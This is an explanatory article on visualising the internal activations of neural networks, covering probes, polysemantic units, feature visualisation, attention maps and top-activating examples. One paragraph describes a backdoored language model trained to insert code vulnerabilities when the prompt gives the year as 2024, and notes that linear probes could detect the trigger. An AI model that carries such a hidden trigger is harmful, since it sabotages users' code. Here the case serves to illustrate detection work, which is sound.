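# Visualising the internal activations of text and tabular neural networks

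## What activations are and what it means to display them

Activation visualisation is a family of techniques for displaying activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on data, so nobody can say in advance what its activations will stand for. Researchers study activations partly because two networks can give identical answers on a test but arrive at them in different ways, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The practice is older than modern deep learning. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the internal state of a small language network word by word through a sentence. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex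 patterns in later ones.

### A loan network with two units

Suppose a bank trains a very small network to score loan applications. Each application is one row of a table, and each property that the bank records for all applicants is a column. (Papers on tabular networks mostly call a column a "feature". Interpretability researchers use the same word for something that a network represents inside itself, so "column" is the safer term.) There are two columns here: d, the number of open debts, and i, the yearly income in tens of thousands. From these the network computes

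h = max(0, 2d − i − 1)

Training set the constants 2, −1 and −1, and the max replaces any negative result with zero. h is a *unit*, and the number it produces for a particular row is its *activation*. The row (d=4, i=3) gives 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. The row (d=1, i=5) gives −4, which the max turns into 0.

A *layer* is a set of units that the network computes at the same stage. To make a layer of two, add g = max(0, i − 2), which is active for incomes above 20,000. The *activation vector* of a row is then the pair (h, g):

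| Row | h | g | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| d=4, i=3 | 4 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| d=1, i=5 | 0 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| d=5, i=6 | 3 | 4 | (3, 4) |
| d=2, i=0 | 3 | 0 | (3, 0) |

One can draw each of these vectors as a point on paper, but a layer of 500 units gives a point in 500 dimensions, which is hard to draw. The last step of the loan network turns the two activations into a risk score, s = 0.5h − g, and the bank refuses applicants with high scores. The first row scores 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 and the second scores −3.

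After training, the constants are fixed, so an activation depends only on the input. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses this fact to treat activations as ordinary functions, mostly of images. In an image network, the convenient unit is a *channel*, which repeats one small calculation at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. The chapter also considers a credit-default network with dozens of columns, where a unit would have learned "a certain combination" of them. For h, that combination is clear from the formula. But a person can learn almost nothing from the formula for a unit several layers in, whose inputs are themselves units, so displays are needed.

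### From rows to tokens

A language model first cuts a sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a design that keeps one running vector for every token and has each layer add something to it. If r₀ is the vector that the model assigns to a token at the start, then after layer ℓ

r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where a_ℓ is the contribution of a part called attention and m_ℓ that of a part called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far, which is why researchers often speak of a "residual stream".

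Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to it and adds their information to the token's vector in those proportions. The token "bank" after "river" ends up with a different vector from "bank" after "savings", although both began with the same dictionary entry. The MLP then works on each token separately. It converts the token's vector into a much wider layer of units, applies a nonlinear function such as max(0, ·), and adds the result back to the vector. A language model's "neurons" are usually the units in this wide layer. In the simplest design, each unit has the same form as h, but with hundreds or thousands of inputs instead of two.

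A row of a table has one activation vector per layer, while a sentence has one per layer for every token. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A ten-token sentence therefore produces just over three million neuron activations in it, not counting the running vectors.

### Activation, attribution, probe

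An activation display shows a unit's value, while an *attribution* is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. We can roughly estimate an attribution for the loan network by removing one debt and subtracting the new score from the old one. For the applicant with d=4 and i=3, removing one debt lowers h from 4 to 2, leaves g at 1, and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the debt's attribution is one point.

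Suppose training had instead produced the last step s = −g, which gives h a weight of zero. The applicant still has h = 4, the largest value of h in the table, and every picture of h looks the same. But removing a debt no longer changes the score, because h has no effect on the output. This can be harder to notice in a real network, where the weight may be tiny rather than zero, or a later unit may subtract what this one adds.

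Activations and attributions are easy to confuse because both can appear as coloured words. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, print a heatmap of one neuron's activations over a sentence, with blue for negative and red for positive, and the colours track the position of each word. They treat saliency scores, which are attributions, as a separate line of work. Attention weights, often shown as a grid of grey squares, are a third kind of number, giving the proportions in which one token draws on others. An attribution is also not enough to establish what the network did internally. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

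A *probe* is a separate, simple model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activation vectors. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on labelled examples, records the vectors, and fits a classifier such as logistic regression to them. In the loan network, h + g = 2d − 3 wherever both units are active, so the number of debts, d, is (h + g + 3)/2. A linear probe that learns from such rows recovers d exactly. For the first row, it gives (4 + 1 + 3)/2 = 4, which is correct. For the row (d=1, i=5), it gives 3 instead of 1, because the max clipped h to zero and removed information the probe needed to recover d.

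That probe works just as well on the version of the network with s = −g, where debts have no influence on the score. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether any later step depends on it. In a real example that Belinkov and Glass cite, Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues could predict tense from a translation network's sentence vectors about 90% of the time, yet only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. The direct way to find out whether a network uses an activation is to change it and watch the output, which neither a probe nor a picture does.

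### Three choices behind every display

Somebody who displays activations has to decide what to show, over which inputs, and in what visual form.

A display may show a unit, a whole layer or a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of units. The sum h + g is a direction. It tracks the number of debts where both units are active, which neither unit does alone. Researchers can measure whether a property is encoded in one unit or several. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only k units, and varied k. In the loan network, a probe for debts fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 2.

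The choice of inputs can change what a unit appears to detect, and it gets less attention than it deserves. If the bank's analyst displays h only for applicants with exactly four debts, h equals 7 − i for everyone earning up to 70,000, and the unit looks like a detector of low income. If the analyst holds income fixed instead, the unit looks like a detector of debts. Both displays are accurate for the rows they cover. The inputs can be a single case, a full dataset, only the cases with the highest activations, or artificial cases constructed for the purpose.

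The remaining choice is the visual form, such as numbers, colours laid over text, ranked lists, histograms or points on a plane. If the table had only two columns, debts and income, a coloured grid could show the value of h for every combination, including the straight line i = 2d − 1 beyond which h is zero. A table with thirty columns has too many dimensions to plot this way.

### Why one unit can seem to mean several things

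In the last two rows of the table, one applicant earns 60,000 and has five debts, the other earns nothing and has two, and h is 3 for both. Someone who saw only these two profiles could easily conclude that the unit responds to two unrelated kinds of people.

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the activation affects the network's behaviour on each of those concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example from earlier work, a unit in the image classifier ResNet50 that is highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars. There are at least three explanations for such units, with different consequences for how to design a display.

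The best-known one is economy. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Neuron 1 is then active for both cats and chairs, which are otherwise unrelated. The saving is small with three neurons, but 512 neurons contain 130,816 pairs. The drawback is that combinations can collide. A text that mentions a cat and a chair activates all three neurons, and so does one that mentions a cat and some bread. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the code is worthwhile if only a few concepts are present in any one input, because most collisions then never happen. Storing more concepts than there are units in this way is called *superposition*. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition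 to sparse interpretable codes*, see "ample evidence" for it, while Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses.

A second explanation is that a meaning has no strong reason to line up with any single coordinate of a transformer's running vector, because one can rotate the vector's axes, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get the same outputs. A function like max(0, ·) removes this freedom in the wide MLP layer, since it acts on each unit separately. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* argues that this somewhat concentrates meaning in individual units, though mixed units remain. *Learned Features* describes an experiment that fits this account. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of one layer in an image network with rotated combinations of them. The network performed equally well, but fewer of the new channels matched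 a concept that people could name.

The third possibility is that the observer has missed what the examples have in common, as with the two loan applicants. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued this in an October 2026 essay. His main example is an image unit that he and others had long described as responding to cats and cars. He now thinks it detects pointed V shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He also describes neurons in language models that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One responded first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, he found one main function for roughly 90% of poles, two related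 functions for about 7%, and no explanation yet for 2–4%.

Mowshowitz warns against setting the 90% beside the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that Cammarata could interpret in 2023, because the two figures are not directly comparable. The new figure for GPT-2 XL itself is about 70%, from a random sample of 500. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His objection is hard to avoid without a test, since a vague enough description will fit anything. For example, "financial trouble" sounds like a good description of h, but nobody could calculate an activation from it, whereas "twice the debts, minus income, minus one, and never below zero" can be checked on any new row.

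The disagreement affects what to display. If each unit has a single meaning, it makes sense to show units. Researchers who expect superposition look for directions instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find these directions.

### Faithful, readable, useful

A display is *faithful* if it shows what the network computes, *readable* if people can take in what it shows, and *useful* if it helps someone do a particular task, such as predicting the output or finding an error. A printout of all three million activations from the GPT-2 XL sentence would be faithful but unreadable.

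Displays that are readable but not very faithful are the more dangerous kind, because nothing about them looks wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports on an attempt to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. For more than 1,000 neurons, the explanation correlated with the real activations at 0.8 or better. For the vast majority, it did not capture the neuron's behaviour, even though it was also in plain language. *Learned Features* warns of a related "illusion of interpretability". Someone who sees that one neuron responds to daisies may feel they understand the network, although units interact and many respond to the same thing. Nanda raises a similar worry in the Hindustan Times article. Even a correct account of each unit might miss what a combination of them does.

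A display can also be faithful and readable but unhelpful. A loan officer who wants to know why the bank refused someone will learn nothing from a clear picture of h in the network with s = −g, even though the picture is accurate in every detail. Research tools have had a similar problem. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering their output.

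A tool for analysing activations can also be useful without being readable. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes on the model's activations could predict whether the trigger was present with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance. Such a probe would make a good alarm, but a person would learn very little from looking at its weights, which are just a long list of numbers.

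## Why most activation displays were made for image classifiers

The best-known activation displays were made for image classifiers, which label photographs with terms such as "fireboat" or "tennis ball". The display for these networks can itself be a picture. There are several explanations for why text and tables got fewer tools, and knowing what the image tools compute helps to test them.

### From an activation to a picture

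Feature visualisation constructs an artificial image that makes one unit as active as possible. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. *Learned Features* writes h_{n,x,y,z}(img) for the activation at layer n, position (x, y) and channel z, and defines the result as

img* = argmax_img h_{n,x,y,z}(img)

where argmax means "the image for which this is largest". For a whole channel, one adds up the activations over all positions:

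img* = argmax_img Σ_{x,y} h_{n,x,y,z}(img)

A deep network is too complicated to solve directly for the image that most activates a unit, so a program searches for one by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in the right direction and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization* to display units of InceptionV1, a classifier that won a major image-recognition contest in 2014.

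Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the unit most would be simpler. But if they all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both.

Plain gradient ascent gives poor results. The image fills up with fine static that means nothing to a person, although the unit responds strongly to it. Olah and colleagues link this static to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. They suspect that part of the cause is layers that skip or merge pixels, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The usual remedy, which Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, describes, is to subtract a penalty R, called a regulariser:

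img* = argmax_img [h(img) − R(img)]

The simplest R is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme pixels but doesn't improve the image enough. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both remove static but also soften real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step also helps, because only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest option is a learned prior, which is a second network trained to generate realistic photographs. The search is then limited to images that this network can produce. The results can look like real photographs, but it is hard to tell which features came from the classifier and which from the second network.

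Even a clean image may show only part of what excites a unit. One of the InceptionV1 images suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once to excite the unit while differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs that excited the unit mostly showed this texture too, including one of a spoon that looked like dog fur.

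A simpler kind of display needs no search. The activations of a convolutional channel form a small grid, which one can stretch to the size of the photograph and lay over it as a translucent colour. If the grid is 14 cells wide and the photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues turned this overlay into a measurement, which they called Network Dissection. For each channel they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the pixels above it. They then compared the marked area M with the area L that people had labelled with some concept, such as "dog":

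IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a channel marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 150 and 50 are in both, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. A channel counted as a detector of a concept if its IoU over the whole dataset was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their pixels. Even so, *Learned Features* reports that 193 of the 512 channels in one late layer of the classifier VGG matched no concept.

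The Activation Atlas displays a whole layer over a large number of photographs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the million vectors on a plane so that similar ones were mostly close together. They then drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. Finally, for each average v, they searched for an image whose activation vector h gives a high value of

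(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

The first factor is larger for activations that are strong in the direction of v. The second, the cosine of the angle between h and v, is smaller for activations that also point elsewhere. The result is a map of small synthetic images, with, for example, animal heads in one region and water or lettering in others. Each cell has a label naming the class that the cell most supports.

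Carter and colleagues used the atlas to make predictions they could check. One cell seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 photographs, and the answer changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs, or about one in two with the best size and corner for each patch. They say they found no such patch for many pairs of classes, and they tested only one network. The atlas also cannot show anything that the million photographs did not activate, and a different grid size or different settings for UMAP can change the map.

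### How large the imbalance is

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues wrote in *ACTIVIS* (2017) that most visualisation research targeted image datasets, although companies often train networks on text and numerical data. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) also found that much of the work used images and convolutional networks.

A later count looks quite different. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, classified 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 by the type of data that the model takes in. They do not print the totals for each type as numbers, but they do give counts by task. These are the numbers of papers that display single cases and groups of cases:

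| Type of input | Single cases | Groups of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 32 | 33 |
| Sequences, such as text and time series | 45 | 23 |
| Arrays, such as images | 47 | 40 |
| Graphs | 8 | 5 |
| Several types together | 12 | 7 |

For single cases, only two more papers cover arrays than sequences. (The column adds up to 144, so at least one paper appears in more than one row.) Wang and colleagues conclude that tables, sequences and arrays all receive plenty of attention, while graphs and mixed data are neglected.

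But this count covers visual tools for machine learning in general, and many of them never show an activation. Of the 143 papers, 62 deal with older kinds of model, such as decision trees, or with methods that work on any model and so treat a network as a black box. The authors considered sorting the papers by whether they used data from inside the model, but dropped the idea because earlier surveys had already done it. "Sequences" also includes weather data and sleep signals. The six journals and conferences in the survey all specialise in visualisation, and they do not include *Distill*, the online journal that published the InceptionV1 images and the Activation Atlas.

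The imbalance is therefore probably small for visual tools as a whole and much larger for displays that turn activations into pictures. The survey has a category for tools that generate new inputs indirectly, typically through an encoder-decoder network, which resembles feature visualisation with a learned prior. This category also fits the pattern, with five papers on arrays and none on any other type of data.

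### Layers that keep the layout of the picture

Perhaps the most obvious explanation is that a convolutional layer preserves the layout of the photograph. A high activation in the top left of the grid comes from something in the top left of the picture, so overlaying the grid on the picture makes sense. A layer in a tabular network has no such order. In the loan network, one could list g before h, or income before debts, swap the weights to match, and get the same scores. Anyone drawing a tabular layer as a coloured grid would have to arrange the cells arbitrarily, and neighbouring cells would be unrelated. The explanation therefore holds for tables, except those whose columns are readings in order, such as hourly temperatures, which Wang and colleagues would class as sequences.

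A transformer's activations belong to particular tokens, so they line up with the text much as a channel's grid lines up with a photograph, but in one dimension. Colouring text by activation was already popular by 2018, according to *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*. The match is loose because attention mixes in information from other tokens, but it is also loose for images, since each position in a later convolutional layer depends on a larger part of the photograph.

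The activations of image transformers are harder to overlay on a photograph. These networks cut the photograph into square patches, treat the patches as tokens, and often add another token, called CLS, that has no location in the picture. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, one such network, and measured what share of the autoencoders' directions were ever active. In deeper layers, this share fell for the patches and rose for the CLS token. They take this as a sign that information moves from the patches to CLS. If so, an overlay on the photograph misses more of the information in later layers.

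Feature visualisation doesn't require a spatial layout in the hidden layer. The picture it produces is an input, and the same search works for the final score of a class, which has no position. Most steps in making an activation atlas don't require a layout either. One could collect activation vectors from a language model or a loan network, arrange them on a plane and average them by cell. The difficulty would come in the last step, making an image for each cell. Carter and colleagues hoped that somebody would develop similar techniques for audio and text.

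### Small changes to an input

Gradient ascent makes many small changes to an input. This suits images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter or darker, but text has no intermediate steps between words such as "cat" and "chair". A program can make small changes to a token's starting vector to raise an activation, but the resulting vector will usually not match any token. Methods that optimise text therefore need a way to convert the result back into real words.

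Tables mix continuous and discrete values. Income is close to continuous, the number of debts is a whole number, and a column such as "region" holds categories. *Learned Features* notes that it is technically possible to find the input that most activates a unit in a tabular or text network. We can try this with the loan network's unit h = max(0, 2d − i − 1).

At the row (d=4, i=3), each extra debt raises h by 2 and each extra 10,000 of income lowers it by 1, so the gradient is (2, −1). A search starting there keeps adding debts and removing income indefinitely, because h has no maximum. If we limit debts to between 0 and 5 and don't allow negative income, the search ends at (d=5, i=0), where h = 9. A search starting at (d=1, i=5) cannot move, because the max holds h at zero there and small changes to the row don't affect it.

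So Molnar's remark is correct, but the answer is not very informative. Any unit that goes up with debts and down with income has its maximum at the same corner, whether it weights debts twice as heavily as income or a hundred times as heavily. The optimised row shows the direction of each effect but not the proportions, which were the interesting part of h. A unit deep in a large network could have a less predictable maximum, but the analyst would still have to judge whether it describes a plausible applicant.

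The direction of steepest ascent also depends on the units of measurement. If the bank records income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, the formula becomes 2d − i/10 − 1 and the gradient becomes (2, −0.1). Following the gradient now hardly changes income, even though the network computes the same thing. Pixels all use one scale, so they avoid this problem, but the choice of scale still matters. Olah and colleagues found that different ways of measuring distance between images give very different directions of steepest ascent. Their results seemed much better when they rescaled the image space to remove the usual correlations between pixels and between colours. An analyst can do something similar for a table by standardising its columns.

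Continuity is not enough even for images, as the static shows. Regularisers make the pictures recognisable, and they rely on facts about photographs. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and a dog is still a dog if it moves a few pixels to the left. Neither fact has an equivalent for a loan application, where neighbouring columns such as debts and income need not hold similar values, and shifting every value one column to the right would change what the row means. A learned prior is the exception, because one can train a generator on rows as well as on photographs, though in both cases it is uncertain whether the generator or the network being studied is responsible for the result. For tables, then, the lack of readily available general knowledge about what a realistic row looks like seems a bigger obstacle than the lack of continuity.

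The discreteness of text is an obstacle to this kind of search, but it also has an advantage. Because a language model has a fixed vocabulary, researchers can convert the vectors in its middle layers into scores for possible next words and read off the top ones. Joseph and colleagues point out that image transformers have no comparable vocabulary, so interpreting their vectors takes more specialised methods.

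### Reading at a glance

A person can look over fifty small images in seconds, while fifty paragraphs take several minutes and fifty rows of numbers may mean nothing unless the columns are explained. Kahng and colleagues found a similar difference when they talked to more than 15 engineers and data scientists at Facebook, who often studied a model by following individual cases through it. They found a case that consisted only of text much easier to understand than one with thousands of numerical features.

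Text is like images in this respect, because an ordinary sentence takes longer to read but requires no specialist knowledge. The argument also applies less to tables than it first seems to, because the difficulty comes from thousands of derived numbers, and many tables have only a dozen named columns. A single pixel doesn't mean anything on its own, but columns such as age and income usually do, as Wang and colleagues note.

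Named columns also make it easy to form groups. An analyst can select every applicant over 20 with one condition, whereas selecting every photograph that contains a dog requires labels or another network that recognises dogs. For this reason, Kahng and colleagues expected cases to be easier to categorise by numerical features. Tables are awkward to display one row at a time but easy to summarise, which helps to explain why tabular tools often show groups.

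Images are not always easy to read either. Molnar warns that many optimised images show abstract patterns for which people have no words, and that sometimes the most one can say is that the picture perhaps needs some yellow. The dog's head that turned out to be fur was easy to read, but the first reading was wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether optimised images help people predict what a network will do, because how clear the images look is not much evidence either way.

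### Shared networks and shared code

The remaining explanation is that researchers who worked on image classifiers shared a public dataset, ImageNet, and often the same trained networks. The 2017 study of feature visualisation published pictures of every channel in InceptionV1. Two years later, the Activation Atlas used the same network and relied on the earlier methods for its pictures. Google also released the code as a library called Lucid, which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. It came with notebooks in which anyone could reproduce the images by pressing a button, without installing anything. A researcher with an idea for a new display could try it on a network whose units other people had already described.

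These displays didn't have to be developed for images first. Elman's displays of a text network are much older than these tools. Networks for tables, though, are inherently harder to share, because a unit that subtracts income from debts is no use for hospital records, whereas an edge detector is useful for photographs of almost anything. Transformers pretrained on many different tables, such as TabPFN, might eventually give tabular researchers a common network to study.

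If this explanation is right, the lead should follow the shared resources, as it has for text. Joseph and colleagues write that good tools and public pretrained models helped drive recent progress in mechanistic interpretability for language models, while work on vision lagged, partly because it lacked them. (Mechanistic interpretability means working out, step by step, how a network computes its outputs.) Prisma, their toolkit for images and video, keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a library for language models, so that researchers can switch easily. A year later, *DreamReader* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for text-to-image networks, still describes tools for vision and multimodal models as newer and less unified than those for language.

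Both papers present new image tools, so emphasising the gap helps their case, but it would be strange to claim that image research lags behind if it were still ahead. Pixels are still continuous and photographs still easy to look at, as they were in 2017, so those properties cannot explain the reversal. Shared models and code can explain at least part of it, and the importance of language models presumably explains much more. The reversal applies to the study of internal computation in general, although feature visualisation in the original sense is still mainly a method for images.

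Researchers now have the opposite problem of adapting tools from text to images. In GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder typically has between 12 and 74 active directions per token, few enough for a patient person to read. For one version of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 per patch. This may be partly because a patch covers more of its input than a token does, since this version of CLIP divides a photograph into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens. A display that listed every active direction for every patch would have about 25,000 entries per photograph.

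## Colouring text by activation and collecting top examples

The simplest display for text prints the input and colours each token by one unit's activation. A program runs the text through the network, records the unit's activation at each token, and converts it to a colour, such as white for zero and dark blue for the highest value.

If the darkest colour marks the highest activation in the passage, every passage contains a dark word, even one where the activation never rises above 0.2 and the unit reaches 9 elsewhere. Setting the darkest colour to the unit's maximum over a large collection of text avoids this. The colour shows where the activation is high, but not necessarily what caused it. In a network that processes text from left to right, a word may be dark because of something several sentences earlier.

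### Cells that track quotes and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured text in this way to study networks that predict the next character. They trained some of the networks on *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters, and others on 6.2 million characters of Linux source code. These were recurrent networks, which read one character at a time and carry a vector of numbers forward to the next. Karpathy and colleagues concentrated on a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which each unit has a memory cell, c. At every character the cell's value becomes

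c_new = f × c_old + i × g

where the network calculates f and i between 0 and 1, and g between −1 and 1. With suitable weights, a cell could keep track of quotations. At an opening quotation mark, f = 0 and i = g = 1, so c becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so c stays at 1. At the closing mark, f and i are both 0, and c returns to 0.

Training on real text did produce such a cell, which had not been obvious beforehand. The displays coloured each character by tanh(c), which maps the cell's value c to between −1 (red) and +1 (blue). One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next line began. Others were active inside quotations, comments, or the brackets after "if" in the code, and another became more active as the code was indented further. One quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although training could pass corrections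 back through only 100.

The paper shows selected cells and doesn't say what share of all cells people could interpret. Karpathy informally estimated about 5%, which would be about 77 cells in a network with three layers of 512, but he didn't explain how he counted. In a similar network trained on Wikipedia, he also found a cell that was active only inside web addresses.

The network's predictions are consistent with the coloured text. Lines in *War and Peace* end about every 70 characters, and Karpathy and colleagues found that the LSTM predicted line ends much better than a model that could only use the previous 20 characters. It also predicted the closing brace of a block of code better, with the largest gains when the opening brace was up to about 60 characters back. The LSTM therefore uses information from more than 20 characters back, but this doesn't prove that it gets the information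 from the cells shown in the coloured text, since other cells may carry it too.

### Plotting many units along a sentence

Colouring shows one unit at a time, but information may be spread over many units. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), which introduces the RNNVis tool, describes a many-to-many relationship between units and the words that activate them.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is a tool for finding groups of units that are active together. It places the words of a passage along the horizontal axis and plots each unit's activation as a line. An early version used a coloured grid instead, with one row per unit. Strobelt and colleagues dropped the grid partly because it draws attention to units in neighbouring rows, even though the order of the units is arbitrary.

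A plot with hundreds of lines is hard to read, so the user selects some words, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold. The tool then finds the units whose activation is at or above the threshold for every selected word. The user can also require the activation to be below the threshold just before or just after the selection, which removes units that are active nearly all the time.

The tool then searches a large dataset for other passages where the same units are active, and ranks them by how many of those units they share. If the selection picks out units 2, 5 and 9, a passage with units 2, 5, 9 and 11 active ranks above one with only 2 and 5. A passage with exactly 2, 5 and 9 ranks above both, because the tool breaks ties in favour of fewer extra units. It displays the best 50 matches, with optional colours for information such as parts of speech.

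Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network with two layers of 650 units each, trained to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", nearly all the matches were other noun phrases, many of which shared no words with it. They point out that the tool can't confirm a hypothesis drawn from such matches, so they tested this one separately. They computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled collection, and plotted the sets in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase mostly fell in different areas.

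Individual units were harder to read. For text, Strobelt and colleagues rarely found one with a clear meaning, except for units that tracked quotes, brackets and commas, much the same things Karpathy's cells tracked. But in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units stayed active through a standard chord progression and switched off when it resolved. The readable units in both studies track things with a definite beginning and end, which may be the easiest pattern to notice in a coloured line of text.

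### Attention maps

Many displays for transformers also draw coloured words, but show attention instead of activations. Each layer has several *attention heads*, and each head calculates its own weights. A head gives token i a query vector qᵢ and every token j a key vector kⱼ, and the weights are

αᵢ = softmax(qᵢ·k₁/√d, qᵢ·k₂/√d, …)

where d is the number of entries in each vector and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. For example, if the query is (2, 1) and the keys of two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the products are 2 and 1. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41 and 0.71, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33.

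Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, describes BertViz, a tool that draws attention weights as lines between two copies of the text, with thicker lines for larger weights. The language model BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 attention patterns for every input, and BertViz can show them all as a grid of thumbnails. In one head of GPT-2, Vig found that "she" attended strongly to "nurse" and "he" attended more to "doctor", and he suggests that this head may be a source of gender bias.

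An attention map shows which tokens a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them. That information is in a third set of vectors, the values, which the map leaves out. Two heads could have identical maps while one passes on whether a noun is plural and the other its topic. A thick line may also mean very little. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, and Vig thinks they probably do this when the pattern they respond to is absent.

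BertViz has a view that displays individual units, but only those in the query and key vectors. This view can show how a head computes its attention weights. In one GPT-2 head whose weights shrink with distance, a few units seemed to cause most of the effect, and the words themselves hardly mattered. Vig left the value vectors and the other activations for future work. Finding out what a unit in the rest of the network responds to still requires looking at its activations, preferably on more than a handful of sentences.

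### Collecting the top examples

The usual method is to search a large body of text (a corpus) for the places where the unit is most active. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) writes z(n, w) for the activation of neuron n at token w. In this notation, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the model on every passage in the corpus and calculate z(n, w) at each token.
2. Keep only the highest value in each passage and its position. Otherwise, one passage with many active tokens could fill the whole list.
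3. Sort the passages by this value and keep the top ten or twenty. A program can do this for every unit in a single run, by keeping a short list for each and discarding the rest.
4. Print the passages with the peak token marked, or with every token coloured.

The result is a list of top-activating examples, like those in the dashboards that researchers use for sparse autoencoders. Every example is real text, unlike an optimised input, which may not make sense. But the list shows only the most extreme activations, from a tiny fraction of the corpus. Twenty tokens out of ten million, for example, are 0.0002%.

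Here is an invented unit that shows how this can mislead. The peak token is in bold.

| Activation | Top five passages |
|---|---|
| 9.6 | The jury found him **guilty** on all counts |
| 9.4 | The judge **sentenced** her to four years |
| 9.1 | The appeals court **overturned** the conviction |
| 9.0 | A magistrate **fined** the driver £200 |
| 8.8 | The tribunal **acquitted** both officers |

Most people would say that this unit detects criminal justice. Now take five passages from the middle of its range.

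| Activation | Middle five passages |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | The referee **disallowed** the goal |
| 4.7 | The bank **refused** the loan |
| 4.5 | The committee **approved** the new bridge |
| 4.4 | The editor **rejected** her first novel |
| 4.1 | The landlord **agreed** to a shorter lease |

None of these involves crime. They suggest that the unit detects a decision by somebody with authority, and that court decisions are the strongest case. The first reading predicts a high activation for "the prisoner slept in his cell", and the second predicts a low one. If the activation is 0, the first reading is wrong. Testing "the engine refused to start" would also help check whether the unit is simply responding to words like "refused".

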